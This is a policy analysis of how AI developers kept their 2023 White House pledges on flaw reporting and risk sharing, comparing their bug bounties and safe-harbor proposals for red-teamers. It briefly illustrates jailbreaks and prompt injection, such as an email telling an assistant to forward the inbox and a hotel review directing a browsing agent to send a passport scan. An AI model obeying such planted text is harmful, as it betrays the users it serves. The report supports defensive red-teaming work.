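# Reporting flaws in AI systems and sharing risk information: what developers pledged in 2023 and what they have done

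## What the companies promised in 2023

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight pledges on safety, security and public trust that large AI companies made to US President Joe Biden's administration. They range from testing models before release to marking AI-generated images. Two of the eight concern information about flaws and risks. In commitment 4, the companies promised to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses in AI systems. In commitment 2, they promised to work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments. Together, the two pledges could allow a problem found by an outsider to reach the developer, and then other developers and governments that may face the same problem.

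Sixteen companies signed the voluntary commitments, in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, on 21 July 2023, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In September 2023 the White House announced eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

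The companies face no penalty for falling short of their pledges, and nobody set up a way to monitor what they did afterwards. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, call the lack of monitoring a key design flaw. The wording of the pledges therefore matters a good deal, and it is short and in places imprecise.

### Flaws, and the ways to report them

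The AI pledges borrow terms that software companies have long used for handling reports from outsiders. Suppose a customer of an online shop changes one digit in the web address of her receipt and sees a stranger's receipt, with his name and home address. A *vulnerability disclosure policy* is a published channel and set of rules for reporting flaws, with or without payment. If the shop has one, she knows where to write and what kind of testing the shop accepts. A *bug bounty* is a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a published scope, so she may earn some money if the shop runs one that covers receipts. If she practices *coordinated disclosure*, she tells the shop first and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay. The shop's programmers can fix this flaw by adding the missing check on who may view a receipt.

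An AI product can have this kind of security hole, since a chatbot is also a website with accounts and a database. Its model can also behave unsafely. "Flaw" here covers both, and means any weakness in an AI system that can cause harm.

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as a role-play script that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. Most jailbreaks work for some requests and fail for others. A *universal jailbreak* works for many or all questions in a forbidden area, so whoever has one can ask follow-up questions until they have complete instructions. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in material that an AI system reads, and the text makes the system act against its user. For example, an incoming email might contain an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and an assistant that sorts the user's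 email might follow it.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections don't fit the receipt example well. No single faulty line of code causes them, so there may be nothing to patch in the ordinary sense, and the developer has to retrain the model or add filters around it. Where to report them is also less obvious. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's transparency page lists separate routes: a disclosure policy with a form for security vulnerabilities, bounty programs on the platform HackerOne that cover both security holes and weaknesses in its safety filters, and an email address for jailbreaks and other safety issues. A company could easily have the first route without the others. Whether that would satisfy the 2023 pledge depends on a conjunction in the pledge's wording.

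### Commitment 4 and its "or"

In the July commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies undertook to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". They acknowledged that weaknesses may remain even after robust red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it. Each company promised either to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" that reward people for responsibly disclosing "weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviors", or to include AI systems in its existing bug bounty program. The September round left this commitment unchanged.

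The second branch is much easier for an established technology company to satisfy. A firm that already pays bounties for security holes in its websites could simply add its chatbot to the list of covered products. A researcher who showed that the chatbot leaks other people's conversations would then be paid, but one who showed that it will explain how to culture a pathogen would be told that model behavior is out of scope. The firm would still have met the requirements of the second branch, because only the first mentions unsafe behaviors.

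The first option is not very demanding either. A company can satisfy it with a single contest, and someone who finds a serious jailbreak a month after the contest closes would have nothing to enter. The companies made no promise about the size of rewards or about opening programs to everyone rather than to a few invited testers. They also said nothing about answering reports, fixing flaws, or refraining from legal action against the people who find them.

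Wang and colleagues gave one point for establishing bounties, contests or prizes and another for including AI systems in an existing bug bounty, so a company that did only one could earn only half the available credit. That is a reasonable way to measure effort, but it is too strict as a test of whether a company kept its word, because the text of the commitment required only one of the two.

### Commitment 2 and its "can"

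The heading of the information-sharing pledge is broad, covering trust and safety risks, "dangerous or emergent capabilities", and attempts to get around safeguards, and it names both companies and governments. But it commits a company only to "work toward" sharing this information.

The only firm duty in the paragraph underneath is to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards and best practices for the safety of the most advanced systems. The White House gave the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, as an example of such a standard. The forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information about advances in capabilities and emerging threats, but the companies did not promise that it would, or that they would send it any information. They also said they "will engage closely" with governments, civil society and academia in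 this work, "as appropriate".

The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, loosened the pledge a little further. Under it, the forum can facilitate sharing "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Companies have to obey the law anyway, so the reference to laws and regulations changes little, but they choose which contracts to sign. A developer that has promised confidentiality to a business customer could cite that promise as a reason not to disclose a failure in the customer's product.

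Neither pledge sets a deadline. The White House described the companies as undertaking the commitments immediately, but a company that joined its first forum in 2026 would not have missed any date in the text. Neither pledge sets a minimum for what must be shared, so a developer that discovers a universal jailbreak for biological weapons questions has no more explicit duty to pass it on than one that discovers a trivial flaw. The recipients are "companies and governments" in general, with no agency, contact point or list of firms. Companies also don't have to prove that they have shared anything. Wang and colleagues note that of the eight commitments, only commitment 6, on publishing reports about models, includes a general duty to make information public, so a company could share a great deal in private without leaving any public record. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should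 have had to publish, six months after signing, an account of what they had done under each heading.

### Which models count

Both the July and September versions contain a scope clause that applies "where commitments mention particular models". In July, it limited those commitments to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which the White House listed as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. The September version replaced the industry frontier with the signing company's own most advanced model, a change that matters most for companies that are not in the lead.

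The July and September clauses differ for a company whose best model in 2023 was well short of GPT-4. If the company releases a model that is better than its earlier ones but still weaker than GPT-4, the September clause covers that model and the July clause does not. A company behind the frontier could therefore have nothing to do under the July version, while the September version covers each real advance it makes.

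Neither version covers the products that people were using when the companies signed. GPT-4, for example, was one of the models that a new model had to surpass to be covered. The September clause also excludes smaller, cheaper models released after a company's flagship, although they may have many more users.

The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to the day of signing, a July signatory comes into scope once it passes GPT-4's level, even if its rivals have since released more powerful models. If it refers to the day of each release, only a model that leads the whole industry qualifies, so a company that never leads has no models in scope. The list of named models favors the first interpretation. It is also unclear which version of the wording applies to which companies. The September announcement did not make clear whether the new wording replaced the old for the first seven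 companies, and when the White House reported a year later that Apple had signed, it did not specify which version. Wang and colleagues treat the September wording as a change in scope. They judged each company by its flagship model but acknowledged that other models may be covered too.

The scope limit affects only part of the two pledges. In commitment 4, the phrase "for systems within scope" appears in the first option, alongside bounties, contests and prizes. The second option refers to AI systems without qualification. Commitment 2 mentions no particular model, so a company far behind the frontier has the same duty to join a forum as OpenAI or Google.

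### How long the pledges last

The companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" come into force. A stated intention about voluntary promises binds the companies only weakly, but it does rule out the excuse that the pledges were meant only for 2023.

It is harder to determine what would end the commitments. The White House did not specify whose regulations count, and most of the signatories sell their products in many countries. It is also unclear what happens when a law covers only some of the same issues. For example, a law requiring companies to report serious incidents to a government would overlap with commitment 2 but would not cover bug bounties. One could argue that only commitment 2 would then lapse, that all eight would lapse, or that all eight would remain until the law covered them all. The first reading seems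 the most sensible, but the clause treats the commitments as a single package and gives no procedure for ending them individually.

Under their terms, the pledges do not end with a change of president. Wang and colleagues point out that Biden's executive order on AI built on the pledges but was separate from them, and that its later repeal did not undo them. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that in early 2025 the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic's website no longer showed several of the 2023 commitments, including the one on sharing information about risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the removal was unintentional and that the company continued to follow the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech (2025). His reply publicly confirmed, after the change of administration, that the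 pledges still applied to one of the signatories.

### The same promises in Seoul

Nine of the companies that had signed in Washington repeated both promises in May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul. Seven other organizations joined them, including xAI, the French developer Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), all sixteen affirmed a list of best practices that includes "to work toward information sharing" and "to incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". The UK government had added more signatories by February 2025.

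The wording is close to that of the White House headings, and the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) describes the new commitments as building on the American ones. The Seoul text leaves out the detail under those headings, with no bounties, no existing programs to extend and no forum to join. Its duty of public transparency covers six numbered paragraphs on assessing and managing severe risks, but not the two promises. A company that signed only in Seoul has therefore accepted the aims of commitments 2 and 4 with even less detail to measure its compliance against.

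### Two ways to read each pledge

The pledges are worded so loosely that honest observers can reach opposite verdicts on whether the same company kept them. It therefore helps to set two standards in advance. The *narrow reading* of a pledge is the least its wording requires, and the *broad reading* is what its stated purpose would require.

Read narrowly, commitment 4 requires a company to have one scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting some kind of weakness in its AI products, and adding a line to an existing bug bounty is enough. The case for holding companies only to this is that a voluntary promise binds them to what they agreed to, and the drafters wrote "or" when they could have written "and". The signatories also ranged from chip makers to sellers of office software, and in September the White House acknowledged in the text that companies have different responsibilities depending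 on their role. A duty that suits the developer of a leading chatbot may make little sense for a firm that mostly builds on other companies' models.

On the broad reading, a company has to welcome reports of unsafe behavior as well as security holes, let outsiders look for them without fear, and act on what they report. This reading rests first on the White House's public statements in both 2023 rounds that companies would be "facilitating" outside discovery and reporting, so that problems could be "found and fixed quickly". Wang and colleagues similarly write that the commitment requires companies to support outside research.

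Some parts of the broad reading have stronger support than others. The strongest support is for covering unsafe behaviors, which are the only example of a weakness in the text. The passage is also about what remains after red-teaming, which under commitment 1 covers subjects such as biological risks and bias, and a bounty limited to data leaks would miss most of that. The duty to repair has weaker support because it comes from the government's summary and the companies' own text doesn't mention it, though it is hard to see why anyone would pay for reports and then ignore them. Legal protection for the finder has the weakest support, since it is inferred from the fact that frightened people do not report flaws.

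The gap is wider for commitment 2. A company can satisfy the narrow reading by joining one body that works on shared standards, even if no information about any risk ever passes through it. This is easy to do, and Wang and colleagues credited all sixteen companies with a forum because all belonged to the same government-run consortium. Still, developers have decent reasons to be cautious about promising more. Sharing a description of a working jailbreak is dangerous, the other members of a forum are competitors, and some of what a developer knows was given to it in confidence.

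On the broad reading, companies have to share what they learn about dangerous capabilities and successful attacks with competitors and governments, early enough for them to act. The heading describes this kind of sharing, and there would be little reason to ask for a forum if companies shared nothing through it. The White House also left out the hedges "work toward" and "can" in its public announcements, where it wrote that "the companies commit to sharing information across the industry and with governments". Still, the operative sentence favors the narrow reading, and a company that joined a forum in 2023 could fairly say at the time that it had done what it signed up for. That answer becomes less convincing over time, because a company that has been working toward sharing since 2023 should have shared something by now.

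Outsiders can also tell more easily which standard a company has met on flaw reporting than on information sharing. Companies mostly share information with each other privately, while public bounty programs publish their scope, which shows whether a developer pays for reports of unsafe AI behavior or only for reports of software vulnerabilities.

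## Bug bounties: which flaws developers pay for

Seven developers run the main bug bounties that cover AI. Six of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) signed the White House commitments, and xAI made a similar promise in Seoul. All seven pay for ordinary security holes in their products, and some pay for prompt injections that harm another user. None has a standing public program that pays for ordinary jailbreaks.

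Bounty rules change quickly, so their dates matter. Microsoft revised the rules of its Copilot bounty 15 times between April 2024 and April 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), which compared seven developers that July, found that OpenAI offered safety researchers early access but had announced no payments. By the end of August, OpenAI was offering $25,000 for a universal jailbreak.

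### OpenAI

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, three months before it signed the White House commitments. TechTarget reported rewards of $200 to $6,500 per flaw, with a maximum of $20,000. By March 2026 the maximum had risen to $100,000, according to DIGIT.

The program covers security holes in OpenAI's software and services. Under an older version of the rules, OpenAI refused to pay for jailbreaks, invented answers or "getting the model to say bad things to you" unless the problem also had a security effect that its staff could verify. It asked people to send such reports through a feedback form, and said it might reward academic research on model safety in a few cases. Researchers had to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorized them to publish, which it aimed to do within 90 days of receiving the report.

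OpenAI was already running this program when it signed, so it met the narrow reading of commitment 4 without changing anything.

OpenAI (2026) later went further. On 25 March, it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that can cause harm but aren't security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. The most important category is the hijacking of AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing websites or sending messages. An attacker might hide an instruction in a hotel review that makes a traveler's browsing agent email her passport scan to the attacker. OpenAI will pay for a report of this attack if it works at least 50% of the time. It will also consider reports of other harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material.

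With the 50% threshold, OpenAI's staff don't have to run an attack a hundred times to find out whether it is real, but the threshold is a rather crude measure of danger. An attack that succeeds 20% of the time falls below it, but an attacker who got 10,000 agents to read the hidden text would still hijack about 2,000 of them.

The other two categories protect OpenAI at least as much as they protect the public. One covers proprietary information, including outputs that reveal confidential details of how a model reasons. The other covers the integrity of accounts and the platform, including ways to get around a ban.

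OpenAI also wants reports of flaws that it can fix. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, a report must concern the design or implementation of an active product, and the problem must have a clear set of steps that would solve it. OpenAI said that it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". That probably rules out much of what researchers who study model behavior would want to report. If a model gave women worse medical advice than men, for example, the remedy would most likely be more training, which looks more like a general improvement than a bug fix.

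Jailbreaks are outside the Safety Bug Bounty, and OpenAI pays for them only in private programs on particular kinds of harm. In its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), for example, OpenAI asked participants to find a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety in a new conversation without triggering the moderation system. It offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. Applications were open for three weeks.

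On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned its latest biological bounty into an ongoing program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. It may also pay smaller amounts for partial success. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement. The program covers GPT-5.6 and later frontier models. It stopped covering GPT-5.5 after 27 July, so a jailbreak that works only on that model no longer qualifies.

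### Anthropic

Anthropic paid for reports of unsafe model behavior well before it opened a public bounty for security flaws. By August 2024 it was running an invitation-only program for safety problems in its released models. Its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* then announced rewards of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard system the company had not yet released. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of harmful questions in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

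Anthropic described this program as in line with the White House commitments. That is fair, because a model that explains how to make a weapon is a clear case of the "unsafe behaviors" in commitment 4.

Developers rarely offer money for jailbreaks to anyone who wants to attempt one, but Anthropic did so in February 2025. For about a week, it put a demonstration version of its Constitutional Classifiers online. These are filters that follow a written list of what a model may and may not discuss. Participants had to get past them on eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's account, more than 300 people took part and four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

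In May, Anthropic (2025) went back to selected testers and offered them up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated version of the classifiers. That program closed on 18 May, and four days later the company moved the participants to a follow-up program that tested the classifiers on its new model, Claude Opus 4. The company also began to accept reports of universal jailbreaks that other people had posted on social media or forums, if the jailbreaks drew out information about biological threats.

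Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets the top reward at $35,000 in its rules of 16 March 2026. People can apply at any time. Anthropic gives those it accepts a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with its current safeguards. It pays according to how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

The top reward has more than doubled since 2024, but the program covers fewer subjects. The 2024 program included cybersecurity, and the one in May 2025 still included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2026 rules cover only biology, so someone who finds a universal jailbreak for nerve agents would not qualify for the $35,000.

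The program also has the strictest secrecy terms of any whose terms are public. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that lets them say that the program exists and they belong to it. They may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it, and they may not describe the classifiers or models they tested. Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak works, since publishing it could help someone make a pathogen, but it is harder to defend after the fix. Fixed jailbreaks can still give attackers ideas for new ones, but a ban with no end date also prevents participants from telling anyone how often they succeeded or whether the fix held.

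Anthropic now handles security holes in a separate program. On 7 May, Anthropic (2026) closed its older disclosure program and directed researchers to a public bounty on HackerOne. It pays for flaws in its infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and invented answers are excluded, but researchers can report them by email. The secrecy terms are much looser in this program. Researchers must wait for written confirmation before they publish, but Anthropic supports their right to publish and lets them report similar flaws to other companies.

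### Google and Microsoft

Google chose the second option in commitment 4 and extended its existing bounty to AI. In October 2023, it described this as one of the most important steps in carrying out the White House commitments (Google, 2023). The bounty covered several kinds of attack on models, including extracting training data and stealing a model, but excluded jailbreaks.

Two years later, Google moved AI flaws into a separate bounty program. The top reward is $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Gemini or Google Search, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The same attack on a less prominent product, such as the coding agent Jules, earns up to $15,000. Bonuses can raise the maximum to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top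 Reward*.

SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and "alignment issues" are all out of scope for Google's bug bounty. However, Google pays for reports of several kinds of damage that an attacker could do with a prompt injection, such as leaking a user's sensitive data without approval. It seems that a researcher has to demonstrate the damage, not just show a model following planted instructions.

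Google also wants reports of harmful content, but through the feedback function inside each product. Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* that this function records the model version and context that the company's safety teams need. Google leaves researchers fairly free to publish. In its late 2024 post *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, it summed up its position as "we buy bugs, not silence" and asked for reasonable notice and time to fix the flaw as conditions of payment.

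Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which started in October 2023, pays $250 to $30,000 for flaws in the company's AI assistant. Eligible researchers can take part with a personal account, under Microsoft's rules on coordinated disclosure. A prompt injection qualifies only if it affects the security of someone other than the attacker. For example, a researcher could earn a reward for planting text in a web page that gets Copilot to reveal a stranger's conversation, but not for making Copilot misbehave in the researcher's own chat.

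Microsoft doesn't pay for harmful content either, though it accepts reports through its usual portal under the label "AI derived harm". In September 2025 it also removed "model manipulation" from the list of flaws with a reward. It tells researchers to report flaws in Copilot's OpenAI models to OpenAI. Microsoft has a separate bounty for M365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, which pays less in at least some categories. For example, a moderate-severity flaw that lets someone manipulate the model's inference earns up to $1,000 in the main program and nothing in the M365 one.

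### Meta, Amazon, xAI and the other signatories

Meta also extended an existing bounty, opening its generative AI features to bounty hunters in 2023, according to its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). In its scope rules, Meta asks for privacy or security problems in its language models, such as ways to extract their training data. A jailbreak that only produces harmful text would not qualify. The minimum reward is $500. The advertised maximum of $300,000 is for taking control of a victim's phone, so it is a poor guide to what an AI flaw would earn.

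Amazon's public bounty covers some AI flaws, and in late 2025 the company announced a private one for its Nova models. CyberScoop reported that Amazon chooses the participants. According to the news summary *Amazon launches private AI bug bounty to strengthen Nova models*, the private program pays $200 to $25,000 and covers flaws including prompt injection, jailbreaks and help with weapons. If that is accurate, it is broader than the programs of OpenAI and Anthropic, which limit payment for jailbreaks to biology. Amazon's cloud division runs a disclosure program that pays nothing, but people who submit flaws there can earn a nomination to a private bounty, according to The Stack's *AWS launches vulnerability disclosure program*.

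As of February 2026, xAI paid up to $20,000 for the most serious security flaws in its products. It asked people who found jailbreaks or prompt injections to email its safety team and mentioned no reward. Its written policy is therefore more restrictive than those of OpenAI and Microsoft, which pay for at least some prompt injections that harm another user.

IBM also has a private program, in which it invites researchers through HackerOne to attack its Granite models and make them act in unintended ways. That description is broad enough to include unsafe behavior. Counting IBM, at least seven of the sixteen signatories have a bounty that covers AI.

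The other nine are Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. A company can run an invitation-only bounty without publishing any rules, so one of these nine could lack a public program and still be keeping its promise. The evidence of gaps is firmer for developers that did not sign in 2023. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no bounty for universal jailbreaks at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

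### What each developer pays for

The table shows whether each of the seven developers pays for reports of each type of flaw. "Unpaid" means the developer accepts reports but offers no reward. "Private" means it pays only people it has admitted to a closed program. "Unclear" means the published descriptions don't address that type of flaw.

| Flaw | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon | xAI |
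|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software security hole | Paid | Paid | Paid | Paid | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| Prompt injection | Paid if it hijacks a user's agent at least 50% of the time | Unclear | Excluded by itself; some resulting damage paid | Paid if it affects the security of others | Unclear | Private | Unpaid |
| Single jailbreak | Unpaid, apart from possible smaller awards in the private biology program | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid | Excluded | Private | Unpaid |
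| Universal jailbreak | Private, biology only | Private, biology only | Unpaid | Unpaid | Excluded | Private | Unpaid |
| Bias or other harmful output | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid | Excluded | Unclear | Unclear |

Developers usually pay for flaws that let an attacker harm another user or the company itself. They are much less willing to pay when the user is the attacker and the victim is someone outside the conversation. The private bounties for biological jailbreaks are the main exception.

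None of the seven advertises a reward for finding bias, although the companies that signed in 2023 promised to test for it themselves.

### What the programs have found

Google has published the most detailed results. It says it received over 140 reports and paid out more than $50,000 in the first year of its AI rewards. About one in six reports led a product team to act on the problem. That rate was similar to the rate for Google's other bounties, so outsiders' reports about AI were apparently about as useful as their reports about ordinary software.

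Much more money went to a small invited group. In April 2025 Google held an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo, for which its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists over 70 reports and more than $400,000 in rewards. That is about $5,700 per report, compared with roughly $360 in the first year of the open program. By October 2025 Google had paid a little over $430,000 in total for AI flaws, so most of that money must have come from this one event. The invited researchers may have found more serious flaws, but the total is still a poor guide to what someone without an invitation can expect to earn from a report.

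Press accounts disagree on how much Google paid through its dedicated AI bounty program in 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* puts the amount at over $890,000. heise online's *Google* report puts it at only $390,000 and gives $890,000 as the total for all AI flaws. The second version is more plausible, because the dedicated program started in October, six months after the Tokyo event. On either account, about 5% of the $17.1 million that Google paid in bounties that year was for AI flaws.

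The other developers' figures are thinner:

- OpenAI's security bounty has rewarded 409 issues since April 2023, according to Particle News' *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty to catch AI abuse*. The count covers the original security program and not the newer safety one.
- Amazon has paid more than $55,000 for 30 validated AI flaws through its public bounty, CyberScoop reported, or around $1,800 each.
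- Meta received nearly 10,000 reports in 2024 and paid $2.3 million for almost 600 of them. These totals cover all of its products, and Meta did not give separate ones for AI.

None of these totals includes how long fixes took, so outsiders can't tell from them whether companies repair reported flaws quickly. The private jailbreak programs are even harder to assess, because anyone who has signed Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement would need the company's permission to publish their own count.

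### The dispute over ordinary jailbreaks

Developers have given several reasons for refusing to pay for ordinary jailbreaks. Google wrote in its 2024 post that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, that jailbreaks are hard to tell apart, and that there may be infinitely many of them. OpenAI argued that safety problems in models are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google also acknowledged in its post that jailbreaks have real negative effects and that researchers kept asking it to include them in its bounty program.

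Many jailbreaks do little harm because they affect only the user's own session. If somebody tricks a chatbot into swearing at him, he is the only person who sees it. OpenAI excludes from its bug bounty jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts that anyone could find with a search engine, and it's hard to see why a company should pay for those.

The argument fails when the harm falls on someone outside the conversation. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describes a jailbreak that the security company Mindgard found in xAI's chatbot, Grok. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that people could adapt the technique to make deepfakes of a real person. A deepfake can harm someone who has never used Grok, no matter whose session produced it. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to Google's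 rules on similar grounds and argues that Google should probably pay for jailbreaks that yield dangerous information.

Paying for jailbreaks can bring in too many reports, because a popular chatbot has a huge number of users and any of them can write a jailbreak without knowing how to program. Duplicates are also hard to identify. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, a rule that is easier to apply to a hole in a particular piece of code than to two role-play scripts, one about a chemistry teacher and one about a retired chemist, that may or may not exploit the same weakness.

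OpenAI and Anthropic have partly solved the problem of defining a jailbreak by testing every submission against a fixed set of questions and reserving the top reward for universal jailbreaks. Few people meet this standard. Programs can also limit the subjects they cover. 0DIN, a bounty program for models from several developers, accepts jailbreaks of IBM's Granite but does not pay for those about illegal drugs or copyright.

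Companies also have ways to handle many similar reports about ordinary software. Anthropic is working on a general fix for one class of flaws in its coding tool Claude Code, and it warns researchers that until then it will probably close new reports in that class as duplicates. Microsoft likewise may not pay for reports of flaws that fit a pattern it is already working to prevent. Either company could treat a known family of jailbreaks the same way.

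Developers can't always confirm a reported flaw, because models are partly random and the same prompt can work once and then fail. Google explained that when its staff can't reproduce a report, they don't know whether the report is wrong or the behavior happens once in a hundred attempts. In the Grok case, Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, but Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually produce the prohibited images.

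A minimum success rate would help, and OpenAI already uses one for agent hijacking, but its 50% threshold would be too high for jailbreaks. The attacker in a prompt injection may get only one chance with each victim, whereas a person trying to jailbreak a chatbot can often submit the same prompt fifty times in an afternoon. If each attempt is independent and has a 5% chance of success, he has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A bounty for severe jailbreaks would therefore need a lower threshold and staff to run each prompt many times, which costs money.

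The lack of a discrete fix seems to me the weakest of the reasons, at least for a complete exclusion. Universal jailbreaks have no single faulty line of code either, and OpenAI pays up to $50,000 for one. Developers can also use reports they can't turn into a patch. Kotsovinos and Flynn write that Google's safety teams need reports about content to diagnose a model's behavior and plan further training, and Anthropic uses its jailbreak bounty partly to check whether its monitoring detects attacks.

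Even if such reports are useful, developers may not need to pay for them. People already publish jailbreaks for fun or professional recognition, and rewards might mostly attract large numbers of trivial ones. But a skilled researcher who can earn $20,000 for a data leak has a good reason to look for data leaks instead. No developer has published figures that would settle the question, such as how many serious jailbreaks it receives through unpaid channels. In 2024 Google planned grants for selected researchers, partly to develop ways of rating jailbreaks and spotting duplicates. When it launched its dedicated program a year later, it still excluded jailbreaks and said that a bounty was the wrong format for problems with content.

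The wording of commitment 4 partly supports both sides. Google, Microsoft and Meta have met it on a narrow reading, even though their bounties exclude jailbreaks. But the pledge was also meant to give outsiders an incentive to report unsafe behavior, and an email address or feedback button lets them report it but gives them little reason to.

On the broad reading, developers can reasonably refuse to pay for most ordinary jailbreaks, but they have no good reason to exclude every jailbreak from their public programs. A company could publish a short list of severe harms, such as sexual images of real people or working instructions for a chemical weapon, and pay for any jailbreak that produces them at a stated success rate. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that such bounties can work for biology. Someone who finds an equally reliable way to get help with a chemical attack can report it to either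 company, but neither advertises a standing reward for it.

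## Legal and account protection for outside researchers

A bounty pays a researcher after she finds a flaw, but she takes most of the risk before that, and most jailbreaks earn no reward. To test whether a chatbot will help someone make a nerve agent, she has to ask it for that help, which AI companies forbid in their terms of use. The company can close her account and, in principle, sue her.

### What testers risk

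The fullest account of these risks comes from Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a paper by 23 researchers and other outside testers. They found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests in their terms of service. A researcher who breaks those terms could face claims under two US laws:

- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have.
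- Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) lets them sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works.

Neither law was written with chatbots in mind, and it's unclear how either applies to someone who only types an unusual prompt. A graduate student can't easily take on the legal risk of being the test case.

Account suspension is the more likely outcome. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image company Midjourney had suspended during public interest research, most often Midjourney. In the one case they describe, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. The lost subscriptions soon cost him hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open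 a new account. Longpre and colleagues withhold the details of most other cases to protect the researchers, so nobody else can check how common suspensions were or what prompted them.

There is less evidence of legal threats. Midjourney warned users that if they knowingly infringe copyright and this costs the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". OpenAI, defending itself against a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times, alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Neither example is a lawsuit against a safety researcher, but the second shows that a developer may call unwelcome testing hacking when it has a reason to.

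Fear of penalties can change what people study even if companies rarely impose them. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly, yet many researchers still hesitated to test its models. Some may choose milder attacks or test only text because offensive images seem riskier. Others share findings only with close contacts, so the developer may learn of a flaw late or not at all. These observations come from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with such research. The conversations didn't include people whom the risks had deterred entirely, so they can't show how much research never happened.

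### Whether the 2023 pledge implies protection

The White House commitments contain no promise about lawsuits or accounts, so a company can meet the narrow reading of commitment 4 while threatening to ban anyone who tests its model. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) nevertheless cited the lack of protection for researchers as one reason few signatories had fulfilled the pledge. They accused companies of discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws.

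That verdict is fair only on the broad reading, and even then the pledge implies less than the memo recommends. A company that promises to encourage outsiders to report unsafe behavior shouldn't punish someone for sending such a report. The pledge much less clearly implies a duty to set up independent appeals or to let universities decide who gets access. Those may be good ideas, but they would require new promises from the companies.

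### The proposal for two safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues describe two forms such promises could take. In a *legal safe harbor*, a developer promises not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows stated rules. In a *technical safe harbor*, it promises not to suspend the accounts of researchers who test its systems in good faith. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue can still lock them out of the model they are studying.

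Under the proposed legal safe harbor, the company would not bring a DMCA claim over the research and would treat it as authorized under the CFAA. It would also waive any of its terms that prohibit the testing, but only for that purpose. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

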